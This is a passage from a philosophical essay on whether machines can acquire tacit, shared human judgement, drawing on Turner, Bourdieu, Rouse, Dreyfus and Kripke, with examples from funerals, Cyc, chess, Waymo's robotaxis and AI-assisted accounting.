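The locals may not share one sense of which remarks are similar, although saying that the visitor must learn it assumes that they do. Perhaps the widow's sister looked at her plate because the cousin had shamed the family, while a neighbour looked at his because he dreads scenes. If the mourners share one hidden framework, a machine would have to reproduce it to judge on the same basis. If they have only similar habits, there is no single basis to reproduce, and we could ask at most that the machine differ from the mourners no more than they differ from one another.

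### The case for something shared

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave one of the best-known accounts of a shared tacit framework. He called the lasting dispositions that people form by growing up in a particular social position *habitus*. A child whose parents have to watch their spending learns what is possible, forbidden and worth wanting long before anyone explains it to her, and she carries these dispositions into situations her parents never met. Bourdieu studied gift exchange among the Kabyle of Algeria, where a man who returns an equivalent gift at once seems to refuse the original gift. He has to wait, and he senses how long without calculating.

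Bourdieu thought that similar living conditions give the members of a class a similar habitus. In passages that the philosopher Joseph Rouse quotes in *Practice Theory* (2007), he claims that this lets people act in harmony without consulting a norm or even dealing with one another directly. For example, two mourners who grew up on the same kind of street, but never met before the funeral, would lower their eyes at the same moment.

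Bourdieu's dispositions are in individuals, although the group's circumstances produce them, while Collins places collective tacit knowledge in the group itself. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, reports that he compares the brains in a society to the connected neurones in a single brain, and describes individuals as parasites on what the society knows. One of Collins's reasons is that an individual cannot decide what counts as doing something properly. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but Collins says this would not be a right move, because the criteria are collective. He also compares the social to gravity as Newton understood it. Nobody can see or touch the social, but it has consequences, and Collins is content to use it to explain other things without explaining it.

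### Turner's transmission argument

Stephen Turner, an American philosopher of social science, thinks explanations of this kind explain nothing. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) argued that if a practice is a tacit understanding shared by a group, it has no plausible way to pass from one person to another. He criticized appeals to paradigms, traditions and worldviews as well as habitus.

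People usually argue for a shared framework by asking what makes communication possible. They reason that the mourners could not understand one another's silences without a common framework, so they must have one. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, which restates an earlier argument, Turner (2014) objects that this confuses two claims. Polanyi and others had argued that stated rules are never sufficient, so people also need something tacit, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same tacit thing.

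Turner's own argument starts from the evidence available to a learner. A child at her first funeral sees faces, hears remarks and gets a nudge when she giggles. She sees her mother wince but cannot see the dispositions that caused it, so she can learn only from what people say and do in front of her.

The same wince can also come from different inner states. The child's mother may feel for the widow, her uncle may fear a quarrel about the will, and her grandmother may dislike any talk of money. The child could acquire any of these dispositions, or develop her own, and her relatives would still think she had learned how to behave.

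Correction doesn't solve this problem, because people can correct only what they notice. Someone will frown if the child giggles, but nobody will notice if she keeps quiet for an odd reason. Turner concludes that even successful training produces only outward similarity. Putting the same tacit thing into every head would require a way of copying it far more reliable than ordinary speech, which people often misunderstand, and he calls this little short of magical.

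Finally, Turner argues that a shared framework isn't needed to explain why a funeral goes smoothly. It is enough that each mourner has habits formed by her own experience and adjusts to the others' reactions. On his account, attending funerals together gives people outwardly similar habits, though it affects each person differently. This reverses the usual explanation of rituals, that people hold funerals because they share a framework.

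One of Turner's examples seems to count against him. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss noticed that French women began to walk in an American way after American films reached Paris following the First World War. Films can't correct a viewer's walk, so the women must have copied what they saw. Mirror neurons, which fire both when a person makes a movement and when she sees someone else make it, might explain how. Turner replies that this mechanism copies visible movements, not the thoughts behind them, and copies them imperfectly. Dancers and non-dancers mirror the same movement differently, and none of the millions who watched Tiger Woods's golf swing reproduced it exactly.

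Turner's argument works better against identical frameworks than against similar ones. He insists that people who really share something must have error-free copies of it, but few of his opponents need to claim that much. His argument also shows only that nothing guarantees sameness, and learners might still end up the same because they start out alike. The newly sighted children in India all saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, though nobody had taught it to them. If people are also innately inclined to notice distress in a face, many children could arrive at the same basis for judging remarks at funerals without copying it from anyone. Turner accepts that some habits of mind blend into what is innate, and he regards where the line falls as an empirical question.

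Bourdieu could make a similar reply, since he thinks people's dispositions match because their circumstances do. Turner answers that everyday experience is less uniform than formal training and so should produce more varied results. Even siblings attend different funerals, or attend the same one at different ages. A follower of Bourdieu could claim only that dispositions within a class are alike on average. This is reasonable, and surveys could test it, but it hardly differs from Turner's own view.

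In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Turner criticises Collins on other grounds, accusing him of using evidence of social interaction to support claims about collective facts. The baseball bat example shows that a fighter depends on how other people respond, but the referee, the opponent and the spectators could each have their own habits of objecting. To establish a collective fact, Collins would need to show that the group knows something that its members' habits and interactions could not explain.

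Cultural differences are still real. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), Turner recalls a Chinese head of department who would fall silent during their conversations. Turner assumed he had been unclear and put his point more forcefully, which deepened the silence. He eventually read in a travel guide that Chinese people react this way when they dislike what they are hearing. Turner thinks people discover practices when something goes wrong between them and someone with other habits. The guide's explanation would have helped him interpret the next silence, but it didn't give him the habits his colleague had acquired growing up.

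### Learning without a common source

In *Brains/Practices/Relativism*, Turner (2002) supported his view with connectionism, the theory that the brain learns by gradually adjusting the connections between simple units. On this theory, each learner adapts to their own history, and nobody receives a framework from a common source. An older theory held that the mind applies stored rules to symbols, as a conventional computer program does. If that were right, two people with the same competence might well have the same rules. In a neural network, however, each new experience changes connections that earlier experience has already shaped, so two learners who start in different states can end in different states, even if both can now do the same thing.

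Turner uses the example of children learning that 2 + 2 = 4. Some count on their fingers, some sing the numbers, and others learn by rote and see the connections later. One child works to avoid humiliation at the blackboard and another because she enjoys getting sums right. They all end up giving the correct answer. Turner thinks it is misleading, even for arithmetic, to say that each child eventually "gets" the same rule and that how she learned it then stops mattering. He thinks it is more misleading for activities in which people have different purposes and there is no answer key.

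Turner also discusses a result that might have undermined his argument. In 1993, Paul Smolensky, Géraldine Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata showed how a network could behave almost as if it followed certain grammatical rules. The network settles into the state with the highest "Harmony", which roughly measures how well its activity satisfies many competing constraints at once. If a language has a single most harmonious state, all its learners might reach it, whatever their histories. Turner accepts that learners may converge in this way when information is plentiful and has the right structure. But he sees no reason why only one state should be the most harmonious, and he points out that speakers of the same language vary.

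A very small network can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose it scores remarks for tactlessness using two clues, a resentful tone (*x*₁) and a hurt look from the widow (*x*₂), each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent.

score = *a* *x*₁ + *b* *x*₂

The score should be 1 for a tactless remark and 0 for a harmless one. Every tactless remark in the training examples has both clues, and every harmless one has neither. Network A starts with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0, while network B starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8. For each example, the training program changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by its clue. Since the clues are always equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. Network A ends with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and network B with 0.1 and 0.9.

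Both networks now score every training example perfectly. In a new example, an old rival of the dead man makes a resentful remark, and the widow laughs. Network A gives the remark 0.9 and network B gives it 0.1. They learned from the same examples, so the difference comes from their starting points.

If the training examples also include remarks like the rival's, which the mourners consider harmless, both networks move towards *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 despite their different starting points. How much a learner's history still matters therefore depends on whether anyone corrects the learner on cases that would reveal the difference. Arithmetic teachers set such cases deliberately, but at funerals they arise by chance and mistakes often go uncorrected, so Turner's hidden diversity is more likely there.

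In large networks, a difference in weights may have no effect. If two internal units swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Researchers therefore tend to compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. For example, they check whether pairs of sentences or pictures with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another.

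*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposed that as models improve, their representations converge, even when some learn from text and others from images. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, supports part of this. It describes a system that translates one text model's representations into another's without seeing the same text represented by both. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between the translated representation and the real one was 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This would be very hard to achieve if each model arranged its representations in its own way.

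*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, reports a more limited kind of agreement. It shows that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. After the researchers corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared, but text models and image models still tended to place the same items close together.

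Both results suggest that separately trained models converge to some extent, as Turner allowed could happen where information is plentiful. The agreement about neighbours is especially relevant because Kuhn thought a pupil acquires a sense of which things are alike from examples. However, the models in such studies often have similar designs and learn from overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that learners with different backgrounds would converge. It is also much easier to agree that two sentences are about funerals than that two remarks are equally tactless.

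### Standards and answerability

Some of Turner's critics think he looked for the wrong kind of thing. Walter Gulick, in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, accuses him of modelling social science on physics, so that a practice could explain behaviour only if it were an object that acted the same way everywhere. Gulick draws on Polanyi to argue that a practice is a purposeful activity that people carry out according to a community's standards of excellence. The standards guide people without causing them to act. A chess player's habits may explain why she reaches for her knight, but saying she played well means judging her by standards that existed before she learned the game. When players die, others take up the game's aims and accept responsibility for maintaining its standards.

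Gulick is right that a list of habits leaves out the standards people judge by. The cousin and everyone he drinks with may habitually talk about money, but that does not make his remark tactful. Still, new members have to acquire these standards somehow, and Turner can ask how two people come to have the same ones. Gulick observes that much of what is central to a practice is explicit. That answers the question fairly well for chess, which has written rules and published games, but less well for condolence, where two mourners may both be committed to "showing respect" and mean quite different things by it.

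Rouse has a better answer, that they need not mean the same thing. He agrees with Turner that practices cannot be hidden regularities beneath what people do. He thinks the deeper problem is that any finite set of actions fits many different regularities (a difficulty Saul Kripke made famous in his reading of Wittgenstein). But Rouse argues that Turner considered only this conception of practices. In the conception Rouse favours, a practice is held together by the way people hold one another to account. An action belongs to the practice if it is appropriate to treat it as a correct or incorrect performance. Treating it that way is also part of the practice, and people can do that correctly or incorrectly too.

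Suppose an aunt takes the cousin aside and says, "We don't talk like that here." This is false as a description, because he just did. She is holding him to a norm, like a parent who tells a child, "We don't hit other children, do we?" The widow's brother may then tell the aunt that she was too hard on the cousin, who had sat with the dying man every night for a month. The aunt and the brother disagree about what tact requires, but on Rouse's account they take part in the same practice, because each is accountable to the other.

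Rouse adds that something must be at stake in these exchanges that no existing rule has settled. He cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who said that Judaism is partly a continuing argument about what it means to be a Jew. Anyone who tries to settle such an argument by announcing the true rule only adds to it. Similarly, if the family comes to agree with the brother, people at later funerals may judge candid remarks more gently when the speaker has done his share of the nursing.

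In *Explaining Normativity*, Turner (2007) objected that this account is uninformative, and questioned whether the idea of a norm adds anything to ordinary explanation. He can describe the same scene without norms. The aunt has a habit of rebuking people, the cousin dislikes rebukes, the brother feels protective, and everyone's behaviour shifts a little. That description is probably enough to predict who will speak next. It is less satisfactory when the brother says that the aunt was wrong. Turner can say that other people would correct her too, but a whole family can be unfair to a cousin, and a later generation may say so. Rouse can allow for that judgement because he doesn't equate being correct with whatever people currently accept, but he treats normativity as basic rather than explaining it in other terms.

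### What each view asks of a machine

If Turner is right, a machine can capture the mourners' judgement even if it works differently inside. All any learner does is converge with others through correction, and the mourners share no inner state for the machine to lack. Researchers could still investigate what the machine bases its verdicts on, but they would have to compare it with mourners tested individually, because an average could hide that the sister responds mostly to who is speaking and the neighbour mostly to how loudly. The machine would pass if its pattern of responses fell within the range of theirs.

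That standard is harder to meet than it sounds. A language model's history differs far more from any mourner's than the mourners' histories differ from one another, so by Turner's reasoning its hidden differences could also be larger. Raters who correct only the differences they happen to notice would leave many in place.

Turner also gives the things that people share in public a larger role than he once did. In the interview with Shove and colleagues, he says that AI makes explicit a lot of what used to be tacit. He compares it with fixing a plumbing problem from a YouTube video, which takes some knowledge but no special training. This works partly because plumbing fittings are standard. Much less is standard about condolences, and although a model can supply the form of a good letter, somebody still has to know whether a particular widow would want one.

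On Rouse's view, a machine taking part in the practice would also have to be able to challenge others and be open to challenge itself, and people would have to be right to hold it responsible, not only the company that built it. The aunt can defend her rebuke, withdraw it or lose the family's respect over it, and she can tell the brother that he is being soft. When a rater marks down a model's clumsy letter, the rater corrects the model, but the model cannot challenge the rater. Collins, who told Richards in *artifictional intelligence* that human intelligence is essentially collective, would want the machine to share the group's life as well.

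Turner and Rouse also differ on what past verdicts show. For Turner, a record of how people have judged remarks is evidence of their habits, and a system that predicts those judgements well has learned much of what there is to learn. For Rouse, the record is only part of an argument that is still going on. A model trained on funerals from before the brother spoke up could match every verdict in its data and still predict the aunt's verdict after the family had come to agree with the brother.

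## Do the arguments against programming tacit judgement apply to machines that learn?

In the first few decades of artificial intelligence, a researcher who wanted a machine to recognise a tactless remark at a funeral would probably have tried to write down what the mourners know, as facts and rules for the machine to apply, rather than train it on examples. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that this rule-based approach could not work. His argument still comes up in debates about language models, although nobody gives these models such rules.

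### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus based his case on the background, meaning the unstated abilities and assumptions that any statement or action depends on to make sense. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), for example, he argued that to recognise a chair, a person has to understand how it relates to other objects and to human beings, who have bodies of a certain shape, get tired and use furniture. He thought it even more obvious that an embarrassing situation is not a set of facts about objects.

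1. To act intelligently in an everyday situation, a person relies on the background to tell what is relevant.
2. The background consists of skills, and people do not hold it as a set of facts.
3. Anyone who tries to replace it with facts and rules needs further rules for recognising when those rules apply, then rules for applying the further rules, and so on.
4. A digital computer can work only with explicit facts and rules that somebody has supplied.
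5. So nobody can program a digital computer to act intelligently in everyday situations.

Dreyfus illustrated the third step with a children's story in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998). Janet wants to give Jack a kite for his birthday, but he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A programmer might add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but this is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, since a child can have too many marbles.

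Dreyfus took the regress of rules from Wittgenstein. He thought people escape it because at some point the situation makes it clear what to do. A computer is not in a situation, so its programmers would have to end the regress with data that mean the same in every context, such as the holes in a punched card.

The second step is harder to establish. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, defended it in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) by raising the possibility that common sense is a matter of knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with water, sand and blocks for several years may learn how each typically behaves without acquiring a theory of solids and liquids. Hubert had conceded in 1972 that the failure to find the rules so far did not prove that there were none.

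John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, reached a similar idea through the philosophy of language. In one of his examples, "cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who was asked to cut a cake and ran a lawnmower over it would not have done what was asked. Masís explains in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen* that Searle believed the background consists of mental capacities that do not represent anything themselves but make representation possible. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* (2025) adds that Searle also recognised a cultural background of shared practices, but gave priority to the mental one, which he attributed to the structure of the brain.

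Dreyfus objected that this puts too much inside the head. He said that someone absorbed in a skilled activity responds directly to what the situation demands, with no separate experience of causing her own movements. If the background is a set of capacities that brains happen to produce, whether training could produce similar capacities in something else is an empirical question, though Searle had separate reasons for denying that a computer understands anything by running a program. But if the background is a living creature's involvement with its surroundings, a system that only processes text lacks it from the start.

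### Entering common sense by hand

The most determined attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong about rules was Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in Texas in 1984. His staff wrote everyday knowledge in a formal logical language, one statement at a time, so that a program could draw conclusions from it. They entered facts such as "every tree is a plant" and "plants die eventually". Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

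*Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, retells a well-known story about Cyc and a man called Fred who was shaving. Cyc's statements implied that people have no electrical parts. Because Fred was holding an electric razor, the program inferred that "Fred while shaving" did have electrical parts, and it asked whether he was still a person. The staff could easily add a statement about people holding tools, but no one had foreseen the need for it. Dreyfus described the same difficulty in his example of the kite.

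Cyc's designers also knew that few everyday statements are true everywhere, so they divided the statements into contexts. In a context for vampire stories, for example, the dead can walk. This prevents contradictions, but the program still needs a way to identify the context it is in. At a funeral, it would have to identify whether an old friend's speech counts as mourning, teasing or both.

The project also tested a prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence. He had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for very great intelligence. He told doubters to multiply these figures by ten. Cyc eventually held tens of millions of statements and found specialised commercial uses, but never acquired general common sense. Minsky's elements may not correspond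 to Cyc's statements, and one project's failure can't show that a better-organised project would also fail. Still, this is about as much evidence as anyone could expect for Dreyfus's third step. Hand-written knowledge does have one advantage, since people can trace each conclusion back to the statements behind it.

Language models handle the kite story easily, and they can also handle versions in which the present is a goldfish or a trumpet, although nobody wrote them a rule about duplicate presents.

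### What changes when a machine learns

The fourth step of Dreyfus's argument does not hold for a trained network. The network runs on a digital computer that follows explicit instructions, but these specify how to multiply and adjust numbers and contain nothing about kites. Dreyfus himself separated the two levels in 1972, when he said that the trouble came from needing explicit rules for dealing with the world, and not from those rules ultimately becoming operations on binary numbers. A network that applies no rule about presents needs no further rule for how to apply one, so the regress never starts.

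By 1988, researchers had revived neural networks after long neglect, and the Dreyfus brothers wrote that networks might show that people can behave intelligently without a theory of the world. In a later paper on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Hubert Dreyfus said that simulated neural networks share crucial structural features with human skill. If the first three steps are right, they are a reason to train machines on examples instead of programming them.

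The brothers also discussed a small network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. Some of its internal units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most did not. With some random starting values, the network learned the relationships without obviously using those features. It could therefore give the same answers as people without basing them on the same features.

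Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, argue that Dreyfus overlooked a way to use human skill without anyone having to state it. They first point out that Dreyfus reported that a particular program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, though critics often say he declared that computers would never play good chess or would never beat a ten-year-old. He also wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and the rules are explicit, as they are in chess. But he classified chess as "uncomputable" in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination.

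A computer could play chess perfectly by following every possible line of play, but there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Nobody knows of a mathematical shortcut for chess like the one for nim. In nim, two players take turns to remove any number of matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can write the number of matches in each row in binary and count the ones in each column. She will win if she always leaves an even number of ones in every column. From rows of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), she should take two matches from the first row, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

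The remaining option was to have experts state rules of thumb about which moves deserve attention. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts know when to break such rules and cannot fully explain how they know.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also drew on 700,000 stored games played by grandmasters. When a position matched one in those games, the program gave a bonus to moves with a good record, based on how often grandmasters had played them, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. Sometimes it played such a move without calculating ahead. It used the results of the grandmasters' judgement without any of them having to explain a move. Martin and Williams suggest that ChatGPT draws on human know-how in a similar way, and they describe the people and the machine together as an "extended-mind cyborg".

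They are right about the gap in Dreyfus's reasoning, but the comparison with Deep Blue has limits. They call the stored games crucial to its victory, though Deep Blue could also examine about 200 million positions a second. More importantly, the stored games helped only when a position had occurred before, and most chess games reach a new position after a dozen or so moves. A language model has to respond to sentences that nobody has written before, so it needs some way of treating new cases as similar to old ones.

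Later chess programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned without human games. AlphaZero started from the rules and played against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. Tact has no such rules, so a system that learns it has to rely on people's judgements in some form.

### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor called the problem of unstated knowledge "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). People know more than they can tell, and so more than they can program. Autor wanted to explain why computers had replaced some kinds of work and not others. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because someone could specify every step. They had much less success with cleaning a hotel room or persuading a client, which people can do without being able to say how. Autor thought this helped explain why employment in the United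 States had grown in both highly paid and poorly paid jobs while the routine jobs in between declined.

Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgement, as they do in a warehouse built for robots, or they can have the machine learn from examples. He was cautious about how well the second approach would work. He pointed out that a traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, and that a machine would have to reason about what the object is for and how a human body would fit it to rule it out. Dreyfus had made much the same point about chairs four decades earlier.

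Today's systems have no trouble with that example. Machines can now acquire a skill that nobody has made explicit, so the paradox is no longer a general reason to expect tacit skills to resist automation. Automating a skill now depends on whether people leave enough evidence of it for a machine to learn from. Radiologists leave thousands of labelled images, for example, while someone comforting a widow at home usually leaves no record.

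### Bodies, needs and what a learner takes for granted

The Dreyfus brothers welcomed neural networks, but they also had doubts about them that did not depend on rules. A useful network has to generalise to new cases as people would, but a set of examples does not determine which new cases count as the same kind. The brothers suggested that people agree on this because they have similar brains, bodies and needs. They wrote that a network might need our desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can move and be injured, to share our sense of what is appropriate.

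In the 1992 edition of his book, quoted in digikar99's *Summarizing 20th century discussions*, Dreyfus made a related point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The rules of a game determine the reward, but in everyday life, he argued, a designer would need a rule for how satisfying each action is in each situation. People have no such rule because they sense directly, through their needs and emotions, whether what they are doing is appropriate.

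Reward models avoid part of this objection because they learn to score from raters' choices and need no such rule. The raters have bodies, have lost people and may wince at a clumsy phrase, so the system can use their sense of what is appropriate without having its own. This works as long as the raters' choices cover the relevant cases and the reward model has learned what the raters were responding to.

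People may acquire some of the background before they have any language. *Inteligencia artificial y comprensión* (Loyola Cortés, 2025) recounts Dreyfus's comparison of American babies, whom adults tease and encourage to respond, with Japanese babies, whose mothers soothe them and value quiet. The contrast is very broad, but children clearly learn from how adults handle them. A language model can learn about this only from what people later say and do, including what they write about babies.

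These considerations explain why people share a sense of what is appropriate, but they don't show that a machine could acquire it only in the same way. A person who has never been pregnant can learn, by listening to others, which remarks pregnant women find intrusive. The brothers also suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain. Language models have none of these, yet they generalise well across a great range of everyday language. That counts against the idea that humanlike generalisation always requires a humanlike body and brain. It leaves open whether the same holds for judgements that depend on things people feel but seldom record. (Whether something without needs or concern for the outcome can be said to judge at all is a separate matter.)

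### Driving

Driving tests these arguments better than conversation does, because it involves a body of sorts, other people and real danger. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) reports that Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars, since nobody could write the skill down as explicit instructions. Lowney also reports that Collins expected computers never to drive through traffic to a destination, because that takes social knowledge. Dreyfus's views on chess have been misreported, which is a reason to be cautious about such second-hand claims. However, Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* quotes a passage in which Collins groups driving in traffic with cycling in traffic, his usual example of a skill that needs collective knowledge.

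The Dreyfus brothers used driving to illustrate their model of how people acquire skills. A novice follows rules that anyone could apply, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan, such as getting to the airport quickly, which makes some things on the road matter more than others, and she begins to care how the plan turns out. A proficient driver immediately senses that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

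Psychologists and philosophers dispute this model. Fernand Gobet thinks it underestimates how much experts analyse and search. He attributes their speed to stored patterns that guide the search. Collins thinks the model neglects culture. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* questions whether every skill begins with rules, since people also learn by watching. A machine trained on examples does not have to begin with rules either.

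Self-driving taxis now cope with ordinary traffic. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in 11 American cities and has completed tens of millions of trips. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles.

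Jacobs explains that the institute's comparison does not entirely favour the machine. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo's cars also kept mostly to slower streets, within areas the company had mapped, so its engineers had partly simplified the surroundings in the way Autor described. Crash rates measure safety, which is only part of what Collins had in mind. Cars that avoid collisions can still be a nuisance, and Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, recalls that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco.

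Waymo's freeway service, which opened to the public in November 2025, revealed more serious problems. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* cites federal records of 13 incidents in which Waymo cars drove into closed construction areas on freeways. In Phoenix, they drove past signs marking the ramp as closed. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and later resumed them. On 5 November, three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, 2026). California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.

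These failures could show that the cars lack social understanding. Officers hold back traffic by driving slowly across the lanes. A driver who has never seen this would probably still realise that they want everyone to stay behind them, and she would notice that nobody else was overtaking. A car that treats the patrol vehicle as a slow obstacle has missed the officers' purpose.

Alternatively, the cars may not have learned enough about rare situations. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called an earlier failure involving a school bus an "edge case". Waymo had tried to prepare for unusual events. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company varied the behaviour of other road users in simulations to produce more training examples, and worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures. But no one can list every way a road crew might lay out cones.

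Waymo's diagnosis fits both explanations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, the company said that its cars might enter construction zones because they failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A failure to recognise a zone could come from too few training examples. Misplaced priorities look more like a lack of judgement about what matters, but more training could correct those too.

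The renewed failures after the summer suggest that the problem went beyond a few missing examples. They don't establish that the car lacked social understanding, because nobody has published a comparison of the scenes in May and November. A better test would use scenes that are new to the car but whose purpose is clear to people. The engineers could train the car on patrol cars holding back traffic, then see how it responds to a farmer waving his arms in front of escaped cows, or to a line of cars with their headlights on behind a hearse. If the training helped there, the earlier failures would look like gaps in experience. If each new scene needed its own examples, the critics would have a stronger case, and Waymo would be in much the same position as the people who wrote statements for Cyc.

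### Who will still learn to judge?

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people become experts. If, as the Dreyfus model holds, people acquire judgement by handling many cases and caring how they turn out, somebody who only reads a machine's finished answer misses most of what would have taught her.

Their main example is an accountant they call Maya, who had worked in restaurant accounting for fifteen years. Her employer gave her three months to build a system for analysing revenue in software she had never used. The code she first pasted in from ChatGPT didn't work. She made progress when she began asking the model to teach her the steps, and she checked its results against her own spreadsheets. She noticed when it returned figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. She also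 got help from a controller in Mexico City who had faced the same problem.

Rousse and Scapini call this ability to direct and check a machine's work "orchestration expertise". Maya had it because she learned accounting before she used AI. A beginner might not have known that the figures were wrong. Maya's is a single anonymised case from a project that one of the two led, so it illustrates their argument but does little to test it. They also cite studies suggesting that employers exposed to AI are hiring fewer junior staff while senior employment stays fairly stable, but they acknowledge that the cause is disputed.

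They propose an apprenticeship in which beginners work with AI under a human mentor. A trainee accountant could leave some calculations to the machine, but she would compare its answers with known cases and hear from experienced colleagues why one answer was adequate and another was not. She could see more cases this way than a traditional apprentice would. Employers would have to keep paying for junior posts after they were no longer needed to get the work done.

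The loss of such posts could eventually affect the machines too. Reward models learn from people who can tell good work from merely plausible work. In fields where only experienced practitioners can do that, developers need a continuing supply of them, at least while standards keep changing and no automatic check exists.

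## Can examples of human judgement settle how to judge a new case?

Experienced people can rate a machine's work on only a finite number of cases, and the machine then has to deal with others. Wittgenstein raised this difficulty with an example that Ginsborg (2020) discusses at length in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. A pupil has learned to continue series of numbers. Given the order "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and he makes no mistakes as far as his teacher has tested him. When she asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he answers that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Repeating the old examples would not correct him, because they fit his understanding as well as hers.

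In 1982 Saul Kripke gave the problem a sharper form. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus, so perhaps she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as she did before. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows that her memory is perfect and she knows everything about her own mind. He asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

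Machine learning faces a version of the problem that doesn't depend on doubts about meaning. Any finite list of judged cases is consistent with every possible verdict on a new case, because for each verdict there is some rule that fits the whole list and also gives that verdict. For example, 20 new remarks can be rated tactful or tactless in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways, all of them consistent with the earlier ratings. If one of these ways is right, or is the one a learner is likely to choose, something other than the list must make it so.

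### Why people continue in the same way

There are several objections to the view that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125, whether or not anybody asked. Some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle, so her dispositions cannot distinguish plus from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on this view she would be correctly calculating some other function. Kripke also objected that a disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning plus concerns what she ought to say.

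Researchers can examine a trained network's dispositions unusually easily, by running it on 68 + 57, or on a new remark, and checking the output. If it returns 28 for 19 + 19, they learn something about what it computes. But nothing inside the network marks the missing carry as a mistake, and researchers call it one because they are comparing the network with addition.

Kripke's own answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that we can say Jones means plus if his answers agree with ours often enough and his wrong answers are not bizarre. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes from this that a machine can produce sequences that fit arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization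 Using a Kripkean Challenge* that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with judgements already recorded. They add that the community's practice settles which continuation is correct but does not show what ability produces it.

In arithmetic, this answer is incomplete. The community has also given only a finite number of verdicts, so the sceptic can still ask which function everybody meant. This is less of a problem for tact if, as Rouse holds, people are still settling what tact requires by arguing about it.

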